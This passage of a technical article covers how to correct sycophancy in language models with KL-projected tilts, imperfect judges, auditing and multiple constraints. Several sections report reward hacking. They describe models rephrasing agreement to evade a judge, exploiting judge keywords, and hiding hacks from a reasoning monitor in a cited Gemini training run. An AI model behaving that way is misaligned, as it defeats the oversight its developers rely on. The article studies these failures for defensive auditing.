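In the running example, completing the correction this way would take much less computation. Suppose that a retrained model agrees 35% of the time. Accepting 80% of its agreeing responses and all others would bring the rate to 30% with only 1.08 drafts per answer. This filter would keep the retrained model's mix of responses within the agreeing group and within the rest, including any changes that training made to it. Restoring the projected policy's mix as well would require the full probability ratios. Both methods would still need the judge.

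### The reward and relax losses

Smith and colleagues propose two ways to train towards a distributional target. One, the *reward loss*, estimates the tilt from samples of the original model, then minimises the network's KL divergence from the tilted policy. This is equivalent to penalised training with $-\lambda A$ as the only reward.

Their *relax loss* doesn't require an estimate of the tilt. For an agreement rate, it is

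$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[A] - c\big)^2 + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),$$

where $c$ is the target rate and the weight $w$ sets the price of moving away from the original model. The best policy is again an exponential tilt, but it always stops slightly short of the target. In the running example, the ideal solution agrees 50.1% of the time for $w = 1$, 35.1% for $w = 0.1$ and 30.6% for $w = 0.01$. Developers have to try several weights, and each trial is a separate training run. The loss also penalises rates below the target, so they should use it only when the trained policy exceeds the limit.

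The squared term needs a correction for sampling noise. In batches of 64 responses, a policy that agrees exactly 30% of the time will usually show a slightly different rate. The squared gap between the two rates averages 0.0033, as if the true rate were 5.7 points off. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise from each batch.

They tested both losses on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model with nine billion parameters, by asking it for children's stories about characters with a given profession. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. Telling the model to make characters male or female with equal probability reduced the imbalance across professions, but much of it remained. They kept that instruction in the prompt and trained the model to balance men and women within each of eight professions. They trained only a small set of added weights, which took about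 six hours on one GPU. A simple rule based on pronouns, titles and first names identified each character's gender.

Both losses reduced the imbalance. Smith and colleagues also ran the 2020 algorithm on the same task, with the same estimated tilt and batch size. At the same distance from the original model, the reward loss left slightly less imbalance than the older algorithm, and the difference was statistically significant. The relax loss left less than a third as much imbalance as the older algorithm but moved the model further. Even the version that moved furthest had a symmetrised KL divergence (the sum of the divergences in both directions) from the original below 1.7 nats per story, and they saw no loss of quality in sample stories.

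They then tested the model trained with the relax loss on six professions it had not been trained on. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Rejection sampling doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same tilt to every new prompt. A network trained to agree less on some subjects might agree as much, or more, on others.

Smith and colleagues also simulated rare outcomes with a model that generates single numbers. The task was to halve the probability of an outcome, using batches of 100 samples. When the initial probability was one in 100, both losses removed 80–90% of the calibration error. At one in 1,000, they removed about half, even though most batches contained no example of the outcome. Performance worsened for rarer outcomes, and Smith and colleagues suspect that larger batches would help.

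In a second simulation, the task was to raise the probability of a rare outcome to 80%, which resembles repairing a model that almost never corrects the user. Both losses succeeded when the probability started at one in 1,000. When it started lower, the relax loss came close to the target on some runs and left the model unchanged on others, while the reward loss never changed it.

Smith and colleagues recommend trying the reward loss first when computing time is limited, because it doesn't require a search over weights. If the results aren't good enough, they recommend moving to the relax loss.

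### Comparing the methods

| Method | Exactness | Cost | Judge needed in use? | Typical shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact for the chosen tilt | 1.75 drafts per answer in the running example, 70 where the trained policy agrees 99% of the time | Yes, for finished drafts | Slow where acceptable responses are rare |
| Next-token correction | Exact only if the predictions of agreement are exact | A prediction for each candidate token | Yes, for unfinished responses | Prediction errors can build up over long responses |
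| Penalised training, including the reward loss | Exact at the optimum, if the network can represent it | An estimate of the tilt and one training run | No | The rate can remain above the limit when training seems finished |
| Distributional policy gradient | Exact at the optimum, if the network can represent it | An estimate of the tilt and one training run on weighted samples | No | About 36% reached against a target of 50% in the 2020 test |
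| Relax loss | Approaches the projection as the KL weight falls to zero | Several training runs to choose the weight | No | Moved Gemma further than the other losses, and two of six held-out professions got worse |

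## When the behaviour is measured wrongly

A judge decides whether a response agrees with the user. It is usually a language model, a small classifier or a probe on the model's internal activations, and it makes mistakes. The projection brings the agreement measured by the judge down to the limit, but true agreement can stay well above it.

### One judge, worked through

Suppose a judge flags 80% of the responses that agree with the user (its *catch rate*) and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The base policy truly agrees 30% of the time, so the judge flags 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of its responses. The trained policy truly agrees 60% of the time, so the judge flags 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%. Developers who see only the judge's figures would set the limit at 31% and tilt the trained policy to meet it. The tilt multiplies the probability of every flagged response by 0.31/0.52 = 0.596 and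 that of every unflagged one by 0.69/0.48 = 1.44.

| Response | Trained policy | Projected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, flagged | 48% | 28.6% |
| Agrees, missed by the judge | 12% | 17.3% |
| Doesn't agree, wrongly flagged | 4% | 2.4% |
| Doesn't agree, not flagged | 36% | 51.8% |
| *Flagged in total* | *52%* | *31%* |
| *True agreement* | *60%* | *45.9%* |

The measured rate is back at its base level, but the repair has undone less than half of the real rise. The agreement the judge misses is now more common than before the repair, because the tilt makes every unflagged response more likely.

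As with any binary feature, the tilt preserves the mix within each group, here the flagged and the unflagged responses. If $m$ is the flagged share after the repair,

$$\text{true agreement} = m\,a_1 + (1-m)\,a_0,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the agreement rates among flagged and unflagged responses, both under the trained policy. Here $a_1 = 48/52 = 92.3\%$ and $a_0 = 12/48 = 25\%$, so the true rate is 0.31 × 92.3% + 0.69 × 25% = 45.9%. (If prompts differ, the rule applies to each prompt separately.)

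No penalty based on this judge can bring true agreement below 25%, the rate that would remain if the repair removed every flagged response. To reach a true rate of 30%, developers would have to bring the measured rate down to 7.4%. That takes a KL divergence of 0.463 nats, two and a half times the 0.184 nats needed with a perfect judge. The repair would also make corrections that the judge wrongly flags seven times rarer. If the judge tends to flag corrections that open with a friendly acknowledgement, the repaired model will mostly lose those.

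With a judge like this, the repair can undo 47% of the 30-point rise, or 14.1 points. The measured difference between the two policies is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true one, and each measured point that the repair removes lowers true agreement by $a_1 - a_0 = 0.673$ points. The product of these two factors, 0.47, is the fraction of the rise undone. It equals the squared correlation between the judge's flag and the truth under the trained policy, so undoing 90% of the rise would take a correlation of about 0.95. The table gives the result for other judges, each with the limit set at that judge's measurement of the base policy.

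| Catch rate | Wrongly flagged | True agreement after the repair | Lowest reachable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| 80% | 0% | 41.5% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 34.7% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 35.9% | 7.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 31.2% | 1.5% |

In this example, missed agreement does more damage than false alarms. Collecting more samples won't reduce either error, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

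These figures assume that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both policies. Suppose preference training also made agreement subtler, so that the judge detects 80% of it in the base policy but only 60% in the trained one. The measured rate then rises from 31% to only 40%, and projecting back to 31% leaves true agreement at 55.5%. Developers should therefore check the judge against human labels on both policies before trusting even the diagnosis.

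### Why the old error rates stop working

Statisticians have a standard correction for misclassification. If a judge has catch rate $s$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

For the trained policy this gives (0.52 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 60%, which is correct. For the repaired policy it gives (0.31 − 0.10)/0.70 = 30%, but true agreement is 45.9%. A team that had validated its judge before the repair would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked perfectly.

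The correction fails because the repair changed the judge's error rates. The repair mainly removed agreement that the judge flags, so the judge now flags only 28.6/45.9 = 62% of the remaining agreeing responses. It also wrongly flags 4.4% of the other responses, down from 10%. With these new rates the formula gives the right answer. If the developers had pushed the measured rate down to 7.4%, the old rates would have given an estimate of −3.7%, and because a rate can't be negative, this would at least have shown that something was wrong.

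A catch rate carries over from one policy to another if both agree in the same ways, even if one agrees more often. An exact tilt based on the judge's flag instead preserves the share of responses that truly agree among flagged responses and among unflagged ones, so these are the two numbers to estimate from human labels and carry over.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies corrections of this kind for model evaluations. It finds that several existing methods become biased when the calibration data, on which humans check the judge, differ in distribution from the test data, and proposes an estimator that remains unbiased under the shifts it considers. However, a correction that relies on a fixed catch rate is no longer valid if the repair changes that rate.

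Retraining may change even the two shares that an exact tilt preserves, because the network produces new responses. Developers then need new human labels for the repaired policy's output.

### Errors in the limit, the gate and the mix of prompts

An error in the limit changes the repaired policy's rate of the behaviour by the same number of percentage points. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time but developers estimate 32%, the tilt strength falls from 1.25 to 1.16 and the repaired policy agrees 32% of the time. A two-point error matters much more for rare behaviours. Mistaking a 2% limit for 4% lowers the tilt strength by 0.71 and doubles the rate of the behaviour.

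Pollsters have the same problem when they take a population total from another survey rather than a census. If they treat the total as exact, their margins of error are too narrow. They can correct this by including the total's sampling error in the final margin. The bootstrap described earlier makes the same correction when it also resamples the base policy's responses.

Gate errors are harder to see because their effect depends on how many users are wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users who state a view are wrong, and the gate classifies 90% of each kind of prompt correctly. It selects 90 prompts from wrong users and 90 from correct ones, so half of the selected prompts are there by mistake. With the agreement rates from the earlier gate example, the selected prompts have the same mix as in the version with no gate. If developers set the limit on these prompts, the repaired policy agrees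 with 33.5% of the wrong users and 86.5% of the correct ones among them.

The ten prompts that the gate missed stay at 60%, so across all 1,000 prompts, agreement with wrong users falls from 60% to 36.2%. The model endorses about 24 fewer mistakes but contradicts about 8 more users who are right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the subject, but calling the gate "90% accurate" makes it sound much safer than it is. Estimating the tilt on hand-checked prompts instead would lower agreement with wrong users to 33%, but the live gate would still apply the tilt to some users who are right.

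A gate's errors may also occur where they do the most harm. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites research showing that language-model judges without a reference answer struggle to assess correctness on questions they can't answer themselves. It also cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. A gate built from a language model will therefore tend to miss the misconceptions that the policy shares, and the policy may be especially likely to agree on those prompts. Developers can use questions with known answers to avoid this problem in a test set, but not for live prompts.

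A change in the mix of prompts can also break an average limit, because one tilt strength doesn't suit every prompt. On prompts where training raised agreement from 30% to 60%, a tilt strength of 1.25 returns it to 30%. On prompts where agreement was 50% both before and after training, the same tilt lowers it to 22%. Where training raised agreement from 30% to 90%, the tilt lowers it only to 72%.

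The mix also affects how often flags are correct. When the trained policy agrees 60% of the time, 92% of the responses that the example judge flags are real agreement. On prompts where the policy agrees 10% of the time, only 47% are, so a tilt on those prompts suppresses more good responses than bad ones.

### A theorem on small scoring errors

Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores lead to small violations of the limit. How reassuring this is depends on what "small" means. Let $g$ be the true score and $\hat g$ the judge's. Their condition is

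$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\,(g-\hat g)(x,y_1) - (g-\hat g)(x,y_0)\,\big|^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two independent responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, the one that the repair starts from. Comparing pairs ignores any constant error that all responses to a prompt share, which cancels anyway when the limit is a margin.

The main text gives the violation as proportional to $\varepsilon$. The appendix gives the constant. In the notation used here, the repaired policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the required improvement by at most

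$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt 2}\left(1 + \sqrt{M}\right), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right].$$

$M$ measures how unevenly the repair reweights the reference policy's responses. It equals the actual sample size divided by the effective sample size, so the running example, where the effective size is 73% of the actual one, has $M = 1.375$. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to convert an average over the reference policy's responses into an average over the new policy's, which introduces the factor $\sqrt M$.

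The same argument works with the trained policy as the reference. For the judge in the worked example, $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ is 0.39 and $M$ is 1.18, so the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 82 percentage points. The measured drop was 21 points and the true drop was 14.1, a shortfall of 6.9. The rest of the gap to 30% arises because the judge also understated the original rise, which the bound does not cover because the theorem takes the required improvement as given. For a judge with 99% accuracy on both kinds of response, the bound is still 22 points, while the actual shortfall is 0.6. So the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a binary judge of ordinary quality, although the real error may be modest.

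Its assumption matters more than its looseness. The condition averages errors over responses that the reference policy already writes, so mistakes on a rare kind of response barely affect it. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it never flags one style of agreement, such as praising the user's reasoning at length and then quietly adopting the conclusion. If one in 10,000 of the trained model's responses has this style, $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ is only 0.01, which looks excellent.

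An exact tilt would leave the style very rare. But if further training made it appear in half of all responses, $M$ would be about 2,500, and the error bound would be 51 points, compared with a true error of 50. Huang and colleagues correctly note that $M$ is finite whenever the scores are bounded, but it can still be enormous.

They also cite a result that a score model fitted to $N$ human comparisons meets the condition with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. But the compared responses have to come from the reference policy, and extra labels on those give little information about responses that only the repaired model produces.

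### Selecting responses and training new ones

Whether a faulty judge is safe to use therefore depends on how developers apply the correction. Rejection sampling only chooses among responses the trained model already writes. With the judge in the worked example, even an infinite penalty would make an unflagged response only 1/0.48 = 2.08 times as common. Best-of-N selection can multiply a response's probability by at most $N$. Shapira and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

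Penalised training has the same safe optimum if it includes a KL penalty anchored to the trained policy. A real optimiser may not reach that optimum, because it changes weights that many responses share and favours the changes that most easily lower the penalty. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical agreement detector is noisy and prone to distribution shift, and that optimising against it risks exploiting its systematic errors.

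Suppose training teaches the model to rephrase some of its agreement so that the judge no longer flags it. Flagged agreement falls from 48% to 27% of responses, missed agreement rises from 12% to 33%, and nothing else changes. The judge now flags 31% of responses, as required, but true agreement is still 60%. This policy is 0.18 nats from the trained one, whereas the exact projection onto the same measured limit is 0.09 nats away. A genuine repair with a perfect judge would also take 0.18 nats, so the divergence alone wouldn't reveal the problem. It would show up in the judge's catch rate, which has dropped from 80% to 45%.

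The general pattern of over-optimisation is well established. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an influential experiment that used a large reward model in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. Optimising against a proxy kept raising the proxy's score, while the large model's score rose and then fell. This happened with both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. With larger proxies, the decline started later and was more gradual.

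Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples, whereas an over-optimised one scores well on them, because the score measures the behaviour wrongly. So testing a repaired model on fresh prompts with the same judge will not reveal the problem.

The early part of those curves is more encouraging for mild repairs, because the true objective improves at first. A repair that moves the policy by a fraction of a nat and stops at a target rate optimises against the judge much less than open-ended maximisation does. However, the experiment concerned general preferences rather than a cap on one behaviour.

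Recent work finds the same weakness in language-model judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used grade-school mathematics problems and open-weight models, and found that judges given no examples were easy to exploit with reinforcement learning. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes how a model may learn to refuse to give one kind of answer at all if the judge used in training is somewhat less likely to accept it. Using several judges did not prevent this when they shared the same tendency.

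An agreement judge could cause a similar distortion. If it were slightly more likely to flag polite corrections than blunt ones, a model trained hard against it might stop being polite when it corrects people.

Optimisers can find such gaps without access to the weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an automatic optimiser discovered, without being directed to, that the judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Copying the judge's vocabulary was an easier way to get a high score than doing the task precisely. On a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, the exploited pass rate was 100%, against a clean baseline of 68.1%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews this and other evidence on exploitation through training, selection and prompts. It cautions that the studies use different tasks and measures, so they support a common mechanism but not a single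 law for how fast exploitation sets in.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can act on a sign of the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by mistake. The run had a penalty for *reward hacks*, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and applied it to the model's written reasoning.

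Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks overall also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

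In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is one small run, and a judge that reads the final answer measures the behaviour more directly than one that reads the reasoning. Still, a developer who looked only at the penalised measure would have recorded a 61% improvement while the model was getting worse. A penalty on internal activations raises a similar concern about the probes that read them.

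### Auditing the judge

The most dependable remedy is to have people label a sample of the repaired policy's responses. In the worked example, labelling 400 random responses would put the true rate at 45.9%, with a margin of about ±4.9 points, which is easily enough to show that the repair had missed its 30% target. If the judge has already scored a much larger sample, developers can reduce the margin by labelling flagged and unflagged responses separately and weighting the two results by each group's share of that sample. The unflagged group is larger and more mixed, so it needs more of the labels. With 87 labels on flagged responses and 313 on unflagged ones, the margin falls to ±3.7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes an adaptive way of dividing calibration labels for the same purpose.

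The labels must stay out of training, as they do in the audit in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). In that audit, a model writes answers, judges them without a reference answer and trains on its own preferences. A separate check compares each final answer with a known solution, but its results are never used in a prompt or a training signal. As training proceeds, the audit tracks the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy, and how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

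The same measures work for agreement. In the worked example, true agreement exceeds the measured rate by 8 points under the trained policy and by 14.9 points after the repair. A widening gap like this is a warning even if the measured rate looks perfect. The study also includes a risk score for ranking settings before optimisation begins. The score is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, multiplied by the model's error rate. For agreement, the equivalent is the share of all responses that agree but that the judge misses, which is 0.2 × 60% = 12% here. Because the score is meant for ranking, 12% is useful mainly when compared with the score for another judge or another group of prompts.

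Human impressions also count as evidence when no formal test exists. Lambert notes that before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new model. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but no deployment test tracked sycophancy.

Improving the judge is worth trying, but progress can be slow. Wahi spent six rounds calibrating a judge of code quality against labels for 54 repositories. Four of the rounds applied the usual advice, such as tighter definitions of each score and instructions to verify step by step. Accuracy rose past its plateau only in the round that made the judge write its rationale before its score, with the criteria unchanged. That raised exact matches by 9.3 points, to 51.85%. People labelled only 15 of the repositories and a model calibrated to human judgments labelled the other 39, so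 the evidence is weaker than 54 labels would suggest. Wahi also found that tuning a judge on ten cases fitted it to those cases rather than to human judgment in general.

Using several judges reduces the problem to the extent that their errors differ. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* summarises research that found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it, partly because their members share errors.

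### Building the error into the constraint

Developers can also change the constraint itself, most simply by replacing each verdict with the rate at which people confirm it. In the worked example, a flagged response would score 0.923 and an unflagged one 0.25, and developers would limit the average score to 30%. The projection then lowers the flagged share to 7.4% and true agreement to 30%. More generally, if a graded score matches the true probability of agreement at every level under the trained policy, on each prompt, an exact tilt based on that score preserves the match, so the repaired policy's average score is its true agreement rate.

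This is only as reliable as the human labels used to estimate $a_0$. With 200 labels on unflagged responses, the estimate is 25% ± 6 points. If the true figure is 31%, no penalty based on this judge can meet a 30% limit. The recoded score also does not prevent retraining from moving agreement into the unflagged group.

A safety margin like the earlier one for sampling error is a poor substitute for a correction this large, because lowering the measured rate by one point lowers true agreement by only 0.67 points. Lowering the target by the same four points, from 31% to 27%, reduces true agreement from 45.9% to 43.2%.

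The earlier one-step correction, which adds the remaining excess in log-odds to the tilt strength, has a related weakness. Here the excess is 0.68, but adding it lowers true agreement only to 37.5%, because the extra tilt acts on the judge's flag and not on agreement itself. Meeting the limit would take repeated audits and adjustments, and with some judges the correction would reach the floor first.

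Relaxed constraints address a different problem, that of a model fitting sampling noise in many features at once. In 2007, Dudík and colleagues analysed maximum-entropy models in which each average has to match its target only to within a chosen width. This adds the width times the absolute value of each tilt strength to the dual function, so a feature whose gap is smaller than its width gets no tilt. For a single upper limit, though, a relaxation of two percentage points just raises the limit by that amount. In the worked example, it would let the measured rate be 33% and leave true agreement at 47.2%. A width chosen for sampling error doesn't correct a judge's bias, and it moves a safety limit in the wrong direction.

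*Worst-case constraints* move the limit on flagged responses in the right direction by requiring true agreement to stay within its own limit for every error rate that the audit can't rule out. Suppose developers label 1,000 unflagged responses and 200 flagged ones from the trained policy, and the intervals for the true agreement rate reach up to 27.7% among unflagged responses ($a_0$) and 96.0% among flagged ones ($a_1$). To keep true agreement within 30% at those rates, the judge may flag at most 3.4% of responses, which raises the minimum divergence from 0.463 to 0.58 nats.

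With only 200 unflagged labels, the worst case is about 31%, and no target is strict enough to meet the limit. Developers would have to collect more labels, find a better judge or accept a higher limit. A worst case calculated from the trained policy's labels also doesn't apply to a retrained model. In the rephrasing example, 48% of unflagged responses agreed with the user.

Pollsters face a similar problem when some respondents claim degrees they don't have. Weighting the claimed graduates to the census share of real graduates mixes two different measures. Pollsters can instead weight to a total from a survey that asked the same question in the same way. Developers do the equivalent when they use one judge for both policies and set the limit at 31% instead of a human-labelled 30%.

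Consistent measurement removes the mismatch but leaves the bias inside each group. The earlier formula for the bias that remains after weighting shows how large it is. Under the base policy, 77.4% of flagged responses and 8.7% of unflagged ones truly agree, against 92.3% and 25% under the trained policy. The remaining bias is therefore

$$0.31 \times (0.923 - 0.774) + 0.69 \times (0.25 - 0.087) = 0.159,$$

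which is the whole 15.9-point gap between 30% and 45.9%. About 11 of those points come from responses that the judge passed as harmless, so an audit that checks only flagged responses would miss most of the problem.

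## Imposing several constraints together

Limiting one behaviour can make another more common. Suppose developers also track *hedging* ($H$), which means making an answer vague with needless qualifications such as "sources differ". On prompts where the user is wrong, the trained policy agrees in 60% of its responses, hedges in 35%, and does both in 10%. The developers want agreement to be at most 30% and hedging at most 35%.

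| Response | Trained policy | Agreement projected to 30% | Hedging then projected to 35% | Both limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and hedges | 10% | 5% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Agrees only | 50% | 25% | 31.7% | 27.2% |
| Hedges only | 25% | 43.75% | 31.4% | 32.2% |
| Neither | 15% | 26.25% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| *Agreement* | *60%* | *30%* | *35.3%* | *30%* |
| *Hedging* | *35%* | *48.75%* | *35%* | *35%* |
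| *KL divergence from the trained policy* | *0* | *0.184* | *0.156* | *0.230* |

The first projection halves the probability of each agreeing response and multiplies the probability of every other response by 1.75. Hedging is much more common in the other responses, so it rises to 48.75%, and many users get a vague answer instead of a wrong one. A second projection that returns hedging to 35% makes every unhedged response more likely, including unhedged agreement, so total agreement rises to 35.3%.

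Alternating the two steps repeatedly is raking, a method used in survey weighting. Agreement is 30.7% after the second cycle and 30.1% after the third, and the policy converges to the one in the last column of the table. The final tilt strengths are 1.53 for agreement and 0.67 for hedging. The agreement tilt is stronger than the 1.25 needed when agreement is constrained alone, because the tilt against hedging partly offsets it. Adding the second limit raises the divergence by a quarter.

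### Predicting side effects from covariances

The derivative of $\log \pi_\eta(y \mid x)$ with respect to one tilt strength $\eta_i$ is $-(g_i(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[g_i])$, where the average is for that prompt. Multiplying by another feature $g_j$ and averaging over responses gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_\eta[g_j]}{\partial \eta_i} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(g_i, g_j).$$

So slightly raising one feature's tilt strength moves every other feature in proportion to its covariance with that feature under the current policy. This lowers features that tend to occur with the tilted one and raises those that tend to exclude it. In the example, agreement and hedging have a covariance of $0.10 - 0.60 \times 0.35 = -0.11$ under the trained policy, and agreement has a variance of 0.24. Raising the tilt strength for agreement by 0.1 therefore lowers agreement by about 2.4 percentage points and raises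 hedging by about 1.1.

Dividing the two numbers gives 0.46 points of extra hedging for each point of agreement removed. This ratio is the difference between the hedging rates of non-agreeing responses (62.5%) and agreeing ones (16.7%). With one binary constraint on one prompt, the tilt preserves both rates, so the ratio is the same however large the repair is. Removing 30 points of agreement adds 13.75 points of hedging, as in the table. With graded features or several tilts, the covariances change as the policy moves, but developers can recompute them by reweighting the samples they already have.

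Developers need to calculate the covariance separately for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose the policy agrees 20% of the time, hedges 20% of the time and does both 2% of the time on half the prompts. On the other half, the rates are 70%, 70% and 47%. The covariance is −0.02 on every prompt, so reducing agreement increases hedging. But pooling the responses gives +0.04, because some prompts attract more of both behaviours, and a developer using that figure would wrongly predict that the repair reduces hedging.

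Covariances also show which extra constraints are cheap. For small repairs, holding a second feature exactly at its current average multiplies the minimum divergence by about

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. A correlation of 0.2 in either direction adds 4% and one of 0.5 adds 33%, but a correlation of 0.9 makes the repair more than five times as expensive. The correlation of −0.47 in the example predicts an increase of 28%, close to the actual 25%.

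An upper limit may require no additional change to the policy. Suppose another trained policy also agrees 60% of the time and flatters the user in 50% of its responses.

| | Flatters | Doesn't flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 40% | 20% |
| Doesn't agree | 10% | 30% |

Projecting agreement to 30% also lowers flattery to 37.5%, so a flattery limit of 40% would need no separate tilt. In general, if the policy closest to the trained one under some of the limits also satisfies the rest, it is the closest under all of them. Developers can therefore start with the most important limit, predict the other averages and add only the limits that the projection would violate.

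When several limits bind, each tilt strength is the rate at which the projected policy's KL divergence from the original model increases as the corresponding limit is tightened. In the hedging example, with both limits met, lowering the agreement limit by one point would add about 0.015 nats, and lowering the hedging limit by one point would add about 0.007.

### Redundant constraints

Two constraints can impose the same condition. For example, limiting agreement to 30% of responses is equivalent to requiring that at least 70% of responses don't agree. If developers impose both, the resulting policy is still unique, but any two non-negative tilt strengths that add up to 1.25 produce it.

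Huang and colleagues show that, in general, the covariance matrix of the features, averaged over prompts, is positive definite exactly when no weighted sum of the features depends on the prompt alone. If the matrix is positive definite at the solution, and some policy stays strictly within every limit, the multipliers are unique. In the example, "agrees" and "doesn't agree" always add to 1, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. The corresponding eigenvector gives the redundant combination of constraints.

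Near-duplicate constraints are more common in practice. Suppose developers constrain the verdicts of two agreement classifiers that correlate at 0.95. The standard error of each tilt strength is then about three times what it would be with one classifier alone, so which estimate is larger means little, although their combined effect is much better determined. Numerical methods also slow down, because the bound that Huang and colleagues prove on the number of gradient steps grows as the curvature of the dual function shrinks.

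Dropping a duplicate constraint solves the problem. The relax loss also avoids it. Smith and colleagues prove that its ideal solution has unique tilt strengths even when constraints are redundant. The loss's penalty on divergence favours spreading the tilt evenly over identical features.

### Solving jointly or one limit at a time

Developers solve for all the tilt strengths together by minimising the same sampled dual function as for one limit, with $\sum_j \eta_j g_j$ in place of $\eta A$ and $\sum_j \eta_j c_j$ in place of $\eta c$. Newton's method computes each step using the function's matrix of second derivatives, which is the covariance matrix. In the hedging example, the first step gives tilt strengths of 1.61 and 0.78, close to the correct 1.53 and 0.67.

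Enforcing the limits one after another is simpler, but after a single pass the result depends on the order, and only the limit enforced last is sure to hold. Limiting agreement first and then hedging gives 35.3% agreement and 35% hedging. In the opposite order, the hedging step changes nothing, because hedging is already at 35%, and the agreement step then raises hedging to 48.75%.

Khalifa and colleagues describe a safe way to add a constraint later. For constraints that fix averages exactly, projecting onto the old ones and then onto the old and new ones together gives the same policy as a single joint projection. The old multipliers can be reused only as a starting point, although Khalifa and colleagues write that they can be reused directly. In the example, the tilt strength for agreement has to rise from 1.25 to 1.53.

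"At most" limits break this rule, and plain cycling through them can miss the closest permitted policy. In the flattery example, suppose the limits are 30% for agreement and 10% for flattery. Projecting agreement to 30% leaves flattery at 37.5%. Projecting flattery to 10% then lowers agreement to 19.7%. Both limits now hold, so further cycles change nothing. But this policy is 0.508 nats from the trained policy, whereas the closest permitted policy agrees exactly 30% of the time and is 0.412 nats away. The first projection applied a tilt of 1.25 against agreement, which was more than needed because the flattery limit also lowers agreement, and later steps did not remove the excess. Imposing both limits together on the agreement-limited policy gives the same 19.7%, because that policy already contains the excess tilt.

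The statistician Richard Dykstra published a correction for KL projections in 1985. Before enforcing a limit again, the algorithm removes the tilt it last applied for that limit, then finds a new one from scratch. In the flattery example, removing the agreement tilt after the first cycle returns agreement to 46%. A tilt of only 0.70 then brings agreement down to 30%, and the tilt settles at 0.65 after more cycles. If removing the old tilt left agreement within its limit, the new tilt would be zero. For limits on averages, this procedure amounts to minimising the dual function over one tilt strength at a time, so it reaches the same answer as the joint method.

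### Training in stages

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model for helpfulness first and safety afterwards. With ideal training, this gives the same policy as training for both together. The earlier derivation covered one limit, and Wachi and colleagues prove the same result for several safety functions, each with its own stage. The order of the stages doesn't matter because each one multiplies the probabilities by an exponential.

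The order mattered in the earlier hedging example because the stages did not use the jointly optimal multipliers, as the theorem requires. Those multipliers are 1.53 against agreement and 0.67 against hedging. Applying the agreement tilt first lowers agreement from 60% to 24.5%, well below its 30% limit, and raises hedging to 51%. The hedging tilt then lowers hedging to its 35% limit and brings agreement back up to 30%. In the reverse order, the first stage lowers hedging to 21.6% and raises agreement to 66.5%, and the second brings both to their limits.

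With several constraints, evaluating the model after each stage, which Wachi and colleagues count as an advantage, can mislead developers. If they adjust the first penalty until measured agreement is 30%, they will choose a tilt of 1.25 and miss the limit after the second stage. They need to find the joint multipliers first, then compare the measured rate at each stage with the predicted rate, which for the first stage here is 24.5% rather than 30%.

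Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and then harmlessness, and also in the reverse order. The results were broadly similar, but the order made a noticeable difference at one setting of the penalty. They suspect that either the network couldn't represent the ideal policy or training didn't reach it. The experiments used only one safety measure, so they don't test the theorem for several measures.

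### When the limits conflict

Some sets of limits are impossible to meet. Suppose every response does exactly one of three things, which are agreeing with the user, hedging and contradicting the user. If the limits allow these at most 20%, 20% and 50% of the time, no policy can meet all three, because the rates must add up to 100% and the limits add up to 90%.

An optimiser won't necessarily report this. If we add the same amount $t$ to all three tilt strengths, every response loses the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. But the dual function changes by

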